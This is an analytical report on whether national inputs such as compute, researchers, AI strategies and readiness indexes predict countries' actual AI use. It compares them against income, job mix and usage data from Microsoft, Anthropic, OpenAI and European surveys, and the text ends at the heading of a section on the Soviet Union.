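# Do compute, talent and national strategies predict which states deploy AI?

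## What the inputs are and how deployment is measured

The United States has more computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) than all other countries combined, but it ranks 21st in the share of working-age people who use AI.

Governments and analysts usually compare countries on AI by their inputs, the things a country has or spends that could lead to AI use. These are chips, researchers, money, data and a published plan. Several organisations combine such inputs into a composite score, called a readiness index, and rank countries by it. National governments, UNESCO and the G20 all use the Government AI Readiness Index, according to Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile it for the consultancy Oxford Insights. Readers often treat a high rank as a forecast that the country will put AI to work. Checking that forecast requires a separate measure of deployment, meaning actual use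 of AI in ordinary work or operations, not pilots, purchases or plans.

The research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records, in *Geopolitics of AI*, that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The ranking comes from Microsoft, which put American AI use at 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, against 18.8% for the world, as IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). In *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*, Microsoft itself contrasted the country's AI use with its AI innovation, in which it placed the country first.

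### Compute, talent and strategy documents

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, mainly specialised AI chips in data centres. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million.

Analysts divide that total among countries in several ways. Epoch AI's customs method tracks chips across borders, but it works poorly for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also lists known clusters of linked chips, and on that basis it gave the United States about three-quarters of world computing performance in May 2025 and China 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries in such data as a lower bound, because they cover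 only verified systems and China discloses little. Stanford HAI also counts data centres. It finds 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times any other country's number, but this count gives a modest server hall the same weight as a giant campus.

The OECD counts cloud regions, the physical sites from which large providers rent out computing, using a method described in its working paper *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. The main limit, as *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges, is that the count shows which types of chip a site offers but not how many.

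None of these figures records who uses the chips. Epoch AI gives this warning about its data on chip owners, since most frontier AI developers run on chips that someone else owns. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes the same point about location, because customers use many of the systems remotely through the cloud. A firm in Oslo can run its customer service on a model hosted in Virginia, and a count of Norwegian chips will not include that use. So even before looking at usage data, there is reason to doubt that domestic compute closely tracks domestic use. Domestic compute probably matters more to AI developers, and to governments and armed forces that will not send their data abroad.

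Talent is harder to count. The usual approach assigns each paper at a leading research conference to the country where its author works. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the bank MUFG, reproduces such a count by *The Economist*, based on papers at the NeurIPS conference, in which China and the United States lead. This approach credits countries with researchers trained elsewhere, so a count of AI doctorates by university would look different. Both counts cover people who invent methods and include very little information about the engineers, managers and clerks who would have to fit AI into a hospital or a tax office, and who may matter more for deployment.

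Measures of national strategy mostly record whether a government has published one. The OECD keeps a database of strategies and policies from 69 jurisdictions. Publishing a strategy costs little compared with carrying it out, and Iida and colleagues note that dedicated AI funding remains a gap in many countries. Levy Yeyati (2025) compares AI rankings in *Are we ready for AI?* and reports that several Latin American governments have published strategies, often in English, to be visible in indexes such as Oxford's, even where the budget to carry them out was negligible. He calls this evidence anecdotal.

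### How inputs become a score

The compilers of an index begin with indicators, single facts that someone can look up for each country, such as broadband coverage, AI papers per head or the existence of a data law. Because the indicators come in different units, the compilers convert each to a common scale, usually 0 to 100. A standard formula is

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value).

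If AI papers per million people range from 0 in the lowest country to 200 in the highest, a country with 50 scores 25. A yes-or-no indicator scores either 100 or 0. The compilers then multiply the score for each indicator or group of indicators by a weight and add the results.

The weights can decide which country ranks higher. In an invented example, one country scores 90 on infrastructure and 40 on adoption, and another scores 60 and 65. The first leads 65 to 62.5 with equal weights, but the second leads 63 to 57 if adoption counts double.

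The 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights index covers 195 countries and has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and then six pillars. Earlier editions scored how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one scores how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, so changes between editions are hard to interpret. China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence and think a complete picture would place China higher still. They describe their framework as normative, a set of things governments ought to think about, which is a different purpose from choosing the indicators that best forecast use.

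| Pillar | What it covers | Input or use? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | A national AI vision, resources for it, international cooperation | Input |
| Governance | Principles and rules for developing and adopting AI | Input |
| AI infrastructure | Compute, technical infrastructure, accessible data | Input |
| Public sector adoption | Testing AI in government, scaling what works, online services | Largely use |
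| Development and diffusion | A mature AI sector, and skilled people to spread AI through the economy | Mixed |
| Resilience | Managing the social, economic and security risks of wide adoption | Input |

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and has four pillars: digital infrastructure, the skills of the workforce and the policies that govern jobs, innovation together with economic ties to other countries, and legal and ethical rules. None of them measures AI use itself. The index relies mainly on general conditions, and Levy Yeyati interprets it as a measure of whether a society could absorb the disruption AI brings.

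The Oxford index is hard to test because it includes adoption pillars. If part of a score already records use, the score will correlate with use whether or not the inputs matter. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation.) Suppose an index has six equally weighted pillars with the same spread, where one measures government use of AI perfectly and the other five are random numbers. The total would still correlate with government use at 1/√6, or about 0.41. If two of the six measured it perfectly, the correlation would be 0.71. Real pillars are messier, and Development and Diffusion is mostly about supply despite its name. Still, a test of inputs against government use should first drop the adoption pillar. A test against public use has less of this problem.

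### Seven indexes, and how far they agree

The choice of readiness index matters because the indexes do not all measure the same thing. *Are We Ready for AI?*, a March 2026 study by the Inter-American Development Bank, found average correlations of only 33 to 47% across seven leading indexes.

In the working-paper version, Levy Yeyati put the scores on a common scale and correlated each pair. The average correlation was 0.47 for five indexes: Oxford Insights, the IMF, Stanford's AI vibrancy tool, the OECD's Going Digital scores and a ranking by the British outlet Tortoise Media. It fell to 0.33 when he added two newer indexes, one on AI governance and one on responsible AI and human rights. The responsible AI index correlates negatively with Stanford's tool, at −0.44.

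The averages hide close agreement within two pairs of indices. Oxford and the IMF correlate at 0.93, so a test of one is nearly a test of the other. Tortoise and Stanford, which look at research and the AI industry, correlate at 0.88. Agreement between the pairs is weaker, and the IMF's scores correlate with Stanford's at only 0.32. China ranks second on both Tortoise and Stanford but much lower on Oxford and the IMF. Estonia ranks 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on Tortoise. India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, while those of the United States are no more than four apart.

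Part of the disagreement between the indices is an artefact of how they are built and compared. Stanford's tool covers only 36 countries, most of them fairly rich, while the IMF's index covers 174. Correlations are weaker among similar countries because small differences and measurement error make up most of the variation (statisticians call this range restriction). Levy Yeyati also allows for different editions and data sources, and the OECD scores are not specifically about AI. But even the innovation and research components, which should measure the same thing, correlate at only 0.58 on average. A claim that "readiness" predicts use is therefore incomplete without the name of the index.

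Levy Yeyati warns in both versions of the study that governments may "invest for the index", spending on what raises their score rather than on what their country needs. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a stated goal of ranking in the world's top 15 for AI. His other examples, such as the United Arab Emirates' high-profile AI ministries, may have more than one motive, and he does not show how much spending the rankings have influenced. Still, even modest gaming makes the index less useful for forecasting. A strategy document is much better evidence of what a government will do if the government wrote it because it intends to act than if it wrote it for the ranking, but the indicator scores both the same.

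### Use by people

Use by people, by firms, by governments and by armed forces are four different outcomes, and a country can be well ahead on one while trailing on another. Use by people has the best cross-country data. The main series is AI user share, Microsoft's estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method, which multiplies three terms:

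AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor).

Microsoft calculates the first term from telemetry, the diagnostic data that Windows computers send back unless the owner opts out. This data shows visits to AI sites. Microsoft excludes anyone with under 90 minutes of total activity in the month. If a country's users share data at a below-average rate, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average, in proportion to the shortfall. For example, if a country's raw figure is 40%, the world average is 15%, and the country's sharing rate is half the average, the adjusted figure is 27.5%, halfway between the two. Opting out is especially common in parts of Europe, so this method pulls some European countries towards the world average regardless of how much people there use AI.

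Microsoft calculates the device term by estimating the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, then rescaling it so that the lowest country gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. This makes the term a relative score, although Microsoft labels it a share of the population in the formula. The AI user share percentages therefore depend on a scaling choice, and the order of countries is more reliable than their exact values.

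Microsoft adds phone use last. It takes each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from the firm StatCounter and assumes that AI use follows the same ratio. It then adds desktop and mobile users and subtracts the overlap, which it calculates as if using AI on one device had no bearing on using it on the other. If 20% of people use AI on desktop and 20% on mobile, this gives 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%, but if they are the same people, the correct figure is 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than they assume and describe the resulting overestimate as slight, though it may not be slight in a country with heavy use on both.

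Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) lists further cautions. A person who visits one of 19 tracked tools once counts as a user, just like someone who works with one every day. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and the 19 tools don't include Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Countries with too little data receive a regional average, so Nigeria, Ghana, Niger and at least eight other West African states all have the same figure, 8.71%, in the 2025 table. A correlation that includes all these countries counts one estimate at least eleven times.

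Device ownership rises with income, so some of the link between income and AI user share comes from the way Microsoft builds the measure. Misra and colleagues also recalculated use among people who are online. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet penetration, AI user share averaged 9% of the working-age population but 23% of the connected population, which is above the 20% average for other countries with enough data. People need a device and a connection to use AI, so the measure can reasonably include access. However, the finding that rich countries use more AI is then partly the finding that they have more computers.

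Microsoft sells AI assistants and cloud services to the governments and firms whose countries it ranks. That interest probably affects what it publishes and how it interprets the results more than the order of countries, since it has customers in most of them. For instance, Misra and colleagues respond to low use in poor countries by recommending investment in digital infrastructure, which is sensible advice and also good for Microsoft. *Global AI adoption in 2025* acknowledges that no single metric is perfect but calls this one the strongest cross-country measure available. Microsoft also distinguishes use from production, and *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) introduced separate indexes for frontier models and for infrastructure.

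The companies that make AI models also publish usage data. Anthropic, for example, breaks down use of its Claude models by country in its Economic Index. These records come from the product itself, so phone use does not have to be estimated from desktop use, and they can show what people use AI for. But each company sees only its own customers, so a country where people prefer a rival's product looks like one that does not use AI. American companies that do not offer their models in China have almost no data on AI use there. The companies also choose what to release, and they have a strong incentive to release figures that show growth.

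### Use by firms, governments and armed forces

Official business surveys are the best way to measure deployment by firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes an annual survey of whether enterprises with ten or more staff use any of a list of AI technologies. Statisticians draw the sample and have nothing to sell, which is a large advantage over company data. But a yes can mean one licence in the marketing department or a rebuilt production line, and the person who fills in the form may not know that half the staff use a chatbot on their own accounts. Comparisons outside Europe are also risky. The US Census Bureau has asked firms of all sizes about the previous two weeks, a much stricter question, so American figures will tend to look too low next to European ones.

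Evidence on governments' use of AI comes from inventories and audits. American federal agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses, and national auditors in several countries have examined the systems ministries run. An inventory depends on what each agency reports and what it counts as AI. A long list may include pilots, and an agency with one system that handles millions of claims can look less advanced than one with forty small experiments. Countries that publish nothing are left out, so a country can appear to use more AI because it discloses more. Auditors can check which systems work, but they do so rarely and in one country at a time.

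There is no comparable measure for armed forces, and public inventories generally leave out military and intelligence systems. The remaining evidence comes from budgets, contracts, official statements, audit reports and accounts from wars. It is biased in both directions, because secrecy hides real systems while ministries and arms makers advertise ones that barely work. Budgets and contracts also measure inputs rather than deployment. Forecasts about military deployment can seldom be scored against anything better than expert judgement.

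### What a fair test of prediction requires

An input has to precede AI use to predict it. The 2025 Oxford index appeared in December 2025, and a Microsoft series gives use for the second half of 2025, so a correlation between them would describe a single moment. It might mean that readiness leads to use, but it might equally mean that visible use prompts governments to write strategies, or that wealth produces both. A proper test would compare an edition of the index from several years ago, as originally published, with use now.

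Rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that says how closely two orderings of the same countries agree. The common version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between each country's two places, squares the differences and adds them up:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of countries.

The ten leading countries in Microsoft's 2025 table, by Misra and colleagues, also lead in its figures for the second quarter of 2026, as reported by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). Norway fell from 3rd to 5th, Ireland and France each moved up one place, and the other seven kept their ranks. The squared rank differences sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so Spearman's ρ for the ten countries is 1 − 36/990, or 0.96.

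R-squared measures how much of the variation in use across countries a predictor accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). With a single predictor it is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a moderate correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. Levy Yeyati points out that a correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16%. The 0.47 average among his five indexes comes to 22%.

The test of whether an index is worth compiling is its incremental predictive power, meaning how much it improves a forecast that already uses simple facts such as income per head. Neither statistic measures this. Suppose income alone gives an R-squared of 0.65, the index alone 0.60, and the two together 0.67. The index looks like a strong predictor by itself, but it adds only 0.02 because most of what it contains is already in the income figure. Almost any extra variable, even a random one, will raise R-squared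 a little on the data used to fit the model, so the improvement has to hold for countries or years that the analyst left out. Income is a hard baseline to improve on, since Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per head and AI user share.

Past use may set a higher bar for an index to beat. The near-identical top tens above suggest that the earlier table would have predicted the later one very well, though the two share a method and any errors that come with it. Past use doesn't help predict which countries will change rank. South Korea rose from 25th to 12th between the two tables, and a useful test of an index is whether any of its scores before the rise set South Korea apart from the countries that stayed where they were.

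## National scores and income tested against usage data

Income per head and the mix of jobs account for most of the differences in AI use between countries. The more elaborate national scores that researchers have tested improve forecasts of overall use very little once income is included.

The clearest test uses occupational exposure, the share of a country's work that current AI could speed up. Although exposure isn't an input like chips or researchers, it ranks countries without using data on their AI use, and the people who calculated it checked whether it predicts that use better than income does. A readiness index also has to predict AI use better than income does.

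### Job mix and income across the world

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculate exposure for 141 countries. They start from scores that researchers at the International Labour Organization gave to occupations. Those researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate each of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to score the remaining tasks. A country's exposure is the average score of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

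n = Σ (c × e) ÷ Σ c

where c is the number of workers in an occupation, e is the occupation's exposure score, and the sums run over 40 occupational groups. If 60% of a country's workers farm, with a score of 0.10, and 40% are clerks, with a score of 0.50, the country's exposure is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26.

Countries' exposure scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large finance sector. Only 3% of workers in Burundi have white-collar jobs (managers, professionals, technicians or clerks). China, Canada and Saudi Arabia are missing because they lack sufficiently detailed employment data, so the measure can't be used for China, one of the two countries forecasters ask about most. The method also gives an occupation the same score everywhere, so a clerk who works from paper files gets the same score as one who works in a database.

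Murugan and colleagues compared exposure with three sets of usage data: Claude use per working-age person in February 2026, OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT use per head in 2025, and Microsoft's AI user share for the first quarter of 2026. Exposure alone predicted usage well. On the fitted line, a country whose exposure is 0.10 higher has about 12 times the Claude use per head and an AI user share about 20 percentage points higher. The fifth of countries with the highest exposure average the 87th percentile for ChatGPT use, and the fifth with the lowest average the 15th.

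They then repeated the regressions with white-collar share and the logarithm of national income per head. These are the R-squared values:

| Usage measure | Countries | Exposure alone | White-collar share alone | Income alone | White-collar share and income | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use per head | 114 | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| ChatGPT use, by rank | 88 | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.874 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
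| AI user share | 106 | 0.611 | 0.651 | 0.599 | 0.670 | 0.671 |

Exposure raises R-squared by at most 0.001 once the regression includes white-collar share and income. Its estimated effect turns negative for ChatGPT and for AI user share, though in both cases the margin of error is larger than the estimate. Exposure adds so little because, although it is built from nearly 3,000 rated tasks and a trained model, white-collar share alone accounts for 91% of its variation, and white-collar share and income together account for 93%.

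Job mix may still matter for AI use. When two predictors carry the same information, a regression can show that a forecaster does not need both, but not which one has the causal effect. Job mix does improve a forecast based on income. Adding white-collar share raises R-squared by 0.03 for Claude and ChatGPT and by 0.07 for AI user share, which white-collar share predicts better than income does. AI use is unlikely to have caused these differences in job mix, because chatbots have not existed long enough to move a country's workforce from farms to offices.

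Two features of the test make all the predictors look stronger than they are. Murugan and colleagues fitted and scored their regressions on the same countries. Their sample also ranges from Burundi to Luxembourg, and almost any measure of development will separate those two.

Among rich countries the fit is much looser. France, the United States and Denmark have nearly identical exposure, at 0.319, 0.323 and 0.324, but their user shares in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) are 47.8%, 31.3% and 31.2%. The line fits the United Arab Emirates even worse. Its exposure is lower than the American figure, at 0.281, so the line predicts a user share about 9 points below that of the United States. Its actual share is 39 points higher, at 70.1%.

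Microsoft's own researchers had also found a strong overall trend that fits rich countries poorly. Misra and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.83 between income and use, which comes mostly from use rising as countries move out of poverty. Use levels off at higher incomes. Most rich countries fall between 25% and 45%, with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates far above that range and the United States and Denmark below the trend line. The researchers compare AI with electricity, internet access and digital skills, each of which depends on the one before. All of them rise with income, and AI use is the lowest at every income level. The earlier stages help a lot in forecasting AI use in poor countries, since people without electricity or a connection will not use a chatbot, but they help little in France or Denmark, where nearly everyone has both.

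Anthropic's data show a similar slope for income but a different ranking of rich countries. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use. Israel scores 7.0, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, 1% more GDP per working-age person goes with 0.7% more Claude use per head, so on that slope a country twice as rich would use Claude about 1.6 times as much per head.

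The United States scores 3.62 on Anthropic's measure and France 1.94, but Microsoft ranks France well ahead of the United States. Part of the difference probably comes from what each company counts. Microsoft counts anyone who opened a chatbot even once in the period, while Anthropic counts conversations, so a small number of heavy users can raise a country's score. Claude is also an American product that is better known in the United States, and many French users may prefer something else. South Korea had the fifth-highest Claude use per head in August 2025, around the time Microsoft ranked it 25th. Both companies find that rich countries use more AI than poor ones, but whether an input predicts the order among rich countries depends heavily on whose data the analyst picks.

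### What an index must add to income

A readiness index has to predict AI deployment better than income does, but the two overlap heavily. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the IMF's AI Preparedness Index and the logarithm of GDP per head. Income therefore accounts for 83% of the variation in the index, leaving 17% that could reflect anything else. The Oxford index correlates with the IMF's at 0.93, so it probably overlaps with income to a similar degree.

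The IMF index overlaps so much with income that it would correlate with AI use even if income were the only link between them. Income correlates with AI user share at about 0.77, the square root of the 0.599 in the table above. The index correlates with income at 0.91, so in that case it would correlate with use at 0.77 × 0.91, or 0.70. A chart of readiness against use would slope firmly upwards, but it would show only that richer countries use AI more.

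What the index adds to a forecast that already includes income depends on how far its correlation with use departs from that 0.70. In symbols,

gain in R-squared = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃)² ÷ (1 − r₃²)

where r₁ is the correlation of the index with use, r₂ that of income with use, and r₃ that of the index with income. If the index correlated with use at 0.80, better than income does, the gain would be (0.80 − 0.70)² ÷ 0.17, which comes to about 0.05 before rounding. R-squared would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. That would be a real improvement, about as large as the one white-collar share provides, and it would require an index that predicts use better than income does by itself.

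Garg and colleagues tested their own national scores this way. They had a language model judge, for 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries, whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of the task under that country's conditions. The same task can therefore count as automatable in one country and not in another, which addresses the case of the clerk with paper files. They averaged the answers for each country and compared the averages with published usage data from OpenAI and Anthropic. To remove the effect of development, they predicted both the scores and the usage figures from income per head, internet use and region, then correlated the parts that these factors did not predict.

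| Usage measure | Countries | Correlation with exposure | After removing income, internet use and region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT use per head, by rank | 109 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Claude use per head | 95 | 0.63 | −0.16 |
| Work-related share of ChatGPT use | 105 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Work-related share of Claude use | 95 | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The link with overall use nearly disappears for ChatGPT and turns slightly negative for Claude, so the score seemed to predict ChatGPT use almost perfectly because it was tracking development. The link with the share of use that is for work gets stronger, which makes sense for a measure built from work tasks. In these data, income and internet access account for most of what can be predicted about how much a population uses AI, while the conditions of work help predict what people use it for. A government that cares about productivity may reasonably care more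 about the work share, which a forecast of overall use would not capture.

These scores come from a language model and include its errors. A second model, given the tasks without any country attached, gave the same answer on whether technology could take over a meaningful part of the task in only 75% of cases. The first model's scores may also reflect general impressions of which countries are advanced, which would make them correlate with development even if its task ratings were poor.

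In another test, Garg and colleagues predicted the share of firms using AI in nine sectors of 23 European countries, each time leaving out the country they were predicting. A model that combined fixed industry scores with a readiness score (AI preparedness) had a typical error of 11.7 percentage points. Adding their country-specific score cut this to 10.8 points, with lower errors in 19 of the 23 countries. An error of 11 points is large when only about one EU firm in seven used AI in 2024. The improvement came from broad differences between countries. Within a country, the scores ranked sectors no better than they did after the country labels were shuffled.

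This test shows that a readiness score leaves a lot unexplained, but it does not isolate what readiness adds to income, because the published comparison does not include a model with income alone. Murugan and colleagues and Garg and colleagues also do not include a country's chips or AI researchers as predictors of use. The case against compute and talent as predictors of public use is therefore indirect. It rests on how much income already explains, the sometimes low rankings of leading AI producers as users, and people's ability to reach models running in other countries. A regression that includes compute, talent and income together could still show that compute or talent helps predict use.

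The parts of an index may also differ in how much they help predict AI use once income is known. After controlling for income, Garg and colleagues found that the share of exposed tasks in which AI is essential correlated at 0.50 with the IMF's digital infrastructure pillar and at 0.07 with its innovation pillar. This is weak evidence because they generated the task scores with a model instead of observing use. It suggests that measures of broadband and computers would help a forecaster more than measures of research.

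### Computers, skills and management in European workplaces

Europe has the best data on what separates countries in AI use apart from income. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke 2026) uses a 2024 survey that interviewed about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 European countries. Asked whether they used AI such as ChatGPT at work, 12% said yes, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. These answers come from workers rather than a technology company, and across combinations of industry and country they correlate at 0.86 with what firms report to Eurostat.

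AI use also rises with exposure, from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of jobs to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. But the same exposure leads to very different amounts of use in different countries. Henseke measures this by estimating, for each country, how much more likely workers are to use AI when their occupation is more exposed. A steep slope means that people in jobs where AI could help are using it. In Portugal and Romania the slope was close to zero, so even workers in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI. Portugal's overall exposure is almost as high as Denmark's in the data of Murugan and colleagues.

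Henseke then asks which national characteristics go with a steep slope. The best by a wide margin is digital intensity, the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time, which correlates with the slope at 0.88. He holds digital intensity constant and tests six others:

| National characteristic | Correlation with the slope, digital intensity held constant |
|---|---|
| Workers who received training in the past year | 0.49 |
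| Abstract content of jobs (problem-solving, complex tasks) | 0.41 |
| Workers' influence over decisions in their organisation | 0.19 |
| Output per worker | 0.04 |
| Workers with tertiary education | −0.13 |
| Self-employment | −0.18 |

Only training and abstract job content are statistically significant. Output per worker adds no explanatory power, and Henseke concludes that the differences within Europe are between digitally intensive and digitally sparse countries rather than between richer and poorer ones.

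This finding is weaker evidence against the role of income than it first appears. If richer countries buy more computers and give more people desk jobs, then holding computer use constant removes the main route by which income could matter, and the correlation would be near zero even if wealth were the original cause. With 35 countries, a measured correlation of 0.04 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.4. The outcome is also the slope of use rather than its level, although the two have a correlation of 0.89. For a forecaster, knowing how many of a European country's workers sit at a computer all day is still more useful than knowing how productive those workers are.

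Digital intensity measures how workers used the previous generation of technology, so it is closer to evidence of past deployment than to inputs such as chips or published plans. Its success as a predictor fits the idea that countries that spread earlier technologies through ordinary workplaces will do the same with AI.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, study firms instead of workers, using Eurostat's surveys of enterprises with ten or more staff in 24 industries and 15 EU countries. The average share of firms using at least three AI technologies rose from around 3% in 2021 to about 15% in 2025. In 2025 the share was above 20% in Sweden, Belgium, Denmark and Finland and below 10% in Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Italy and France.

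Microsoft's measure ranks France fifth in the world for AI use by people and Denmark 22nd, but Danish firms use AI far more widely than French firms. A single forecast of which countries "will use AI" will therefore be wrong about France for either people or firms. Estonia also stands out, ranking fifth in the world on the IMF's preparedness index.

Cette and colleagues relate AI use in each industry to conditions measured before the period began, except for the obstacles firms reported, which are current. They standardise the variables, so an estimate of 0.2 means that an industry one standard deviation higher on the predictor is 0.2 standard deviations higher on AI use. The estimates below are for the use of three or more technologies.

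- Skills: training in information technology, and the employment of specialists in it, had an estimate of 0.20.
- Organisational capital, which mostly reflects investment in managerial skills, had an estimate of 0.18. In the 2025 data alone it was 0.47.
- Regulation: strict rules on hiring and firing went with less AI use in industries with high staff turnover. So did rules that limit competition among suppliers of energy, transport, communications and business services, though that estimate was smaller and less certain.
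- Public support for research and development had a positive estimate of 0.10, on the edge of statistical significance.
- Digital access, meaning internet access for staff, fast broadband and a company website, had an estimate too small to distinguish from zero.

Of the items here, research support is the most similar to what raises a country's score on readiness indexes, but its effect is weak and limited to firms that use several kinds of AI. Digital access probably does not matter here because most EU firms of this size already have it. It could still be decisive in countries where many firms lack it.

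Between 2021 and 2024, firms' reported concerns about law, ethics, privacy and cost were associated with lower AI use. By 2025, the obstacles associated with lower use were lack of expertise, unsuitable data and incompatible systems. Cette and colleagues suggest that firms first hesitate over whether to use a new technology and later struggle to make it work. If so, an index that gives weight to AI laws and ethical principles may have measured something relevant to adoption in the first few years but may be getting less useful for forecasting it now.

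The study's regressions include country fixed effects, so they compare industries within each country and cannot estimate the effect of anything that affects a whole country equally, such as its income, culture or general quality of institutions. The study examines national policies by testing whether they matter more in industries that are more exposed to them. It can therefore show that Italian industries with more organisational capital use more AI than the average Italian industry, but not how much of the gap in AI use between Italy and Sweden comes from management.

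Bick and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly by comparing workers in the United States and Europe. According to Henseke's summary, differences in how firms manage people account for most of the gap in AI use at work, largely because better-managed firms encourage their staff to use AI and give them tools and training. Americans use AI more than Europeans in this comparison, but less than many Europeans in Microsoft's. This could be because Americans use AI more at work and less elsewhere, or because Microsoft's adjustments distort the European figures. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

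Henseke's findings fit only partly. AI use rose more with exposure to AI among workers who had more say over their organisation's decisions, but the relationship was not reliably steeper in countries where workers have more say. The three studies also use different measures of management: encouragement by employers in Bick's, investment in managerial skills in Cette's, and the influence of employees in Henseke's. Encouragement is nearly part of adoption itself, since a firm that hands out AI licences will have more AI users. It would be more useful to a forecaster to know how that firm differed three years earlier. Organisational capital is a better candidate for a predictor because Cette and colleagues measure it before the sample begins.

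### The top five of one index

A small example shows how easily this kind of test goes wrong. The 2024 edition of the Oxford Insights index ranked the United States first, followed by Singapore, South Korea, France and the United Kingdom. The table compares that ranking with Microsoft's figures for AI user share in the first quarter of 2026, so the scores predate the usage data.

| Country | Place on index | AI user share | Place on use | d | d² |
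|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 31.3% | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Singapore | 2 | 63.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 3 | 37.1% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| France | 4 | 47.8% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 42.2% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 26, and Spearman's formula gives

ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

The correlation of −0.3 among the five most "ready" governments is almost no evidence that more readiness goes with less use. It becomes +0.4 without the United States, and −0.1 with Microsoft's figures for the first half of 2025, when South Korea was still just behind the United States. Five countries can be ranked in 120 orders, and 41 of those orders give a correlation of −0.3 or lower. If the index had no relation to use, a result at least this negative would occur about one time in three.

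Now add five countries that score lower on the index and use AI less than any of the first five. They are easy to find, because only 26 economies had a user share above 30% in that quarter. Suppose first that the index puts the five newcomers in exactly the right order. They take places six to ten on both lists and add nothing to the sum of squared differences, which stays at 26. The formula now has ten countries in it:

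ρ = 1 − (6 × 26) ÷ (10 × 99) = 1 − 156/990 = 0.84.

If the index instead ranked the newcomers in exactly the reverse order of their AI use, they would add 40 to the sum, bringing it to 66, and the correlation would still be 0.60, which many analysts would call strong. The order would be wrong within both the top five and the bottom five, so the correlation would come entirely from ranking one group above the other.

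This is range restriction at work. If the relation between a score and an outcome is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, the correlation within a narrower group is

r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation among all countries and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread among all countries. Take an index that correlates with use at 0.80 worldwide, and a group of leading countries whose scores vary a quarter as much as the world's. Within that group the correlation falls to 0.32, though the relation itself has not changed at all. The line is just as steep as before, but the group covers so little of it that the scatter dominates.

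A good correlation between an index and AI use across 195 countries does not validate the index, because it partly reflects large differences that income also predicts, such as Singapore using more AI than Niger. Nor does a poor correlation among the top five countries refute it. Income is also a weaker predictor over a narrow range. Appel and colleagues found that it accounts for less than half of the variation in Claude use between American states, with Utah well ahead of the much richer California. Governments in rich countries mostly want to know how they will compare with one another, and every predictor is weakest for that comparison.

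A useful test within that group would cover all of the roughly 40 rich countries, hold income constant, and use an edition of the index that predates the period of use. With 40 countries, a correlation of about 0.31 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, whereas with five, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be.

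## The Soviet Union: strong science, slow adoption

Readiness indexes are too new to compare with decades of later use, but the Soviet Union allows a longer comparison. In the 1950s American officials were obsessed with the prospect of the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in output and military production, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a review of the agency's own forecasts. The Soviet Union had the scientists, research budget and inventions to justify the fear. By the 1970s its productivity growth had slowed, and its factories were using older technology than Western ones.

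### Innovation capacity and diffusion capacity

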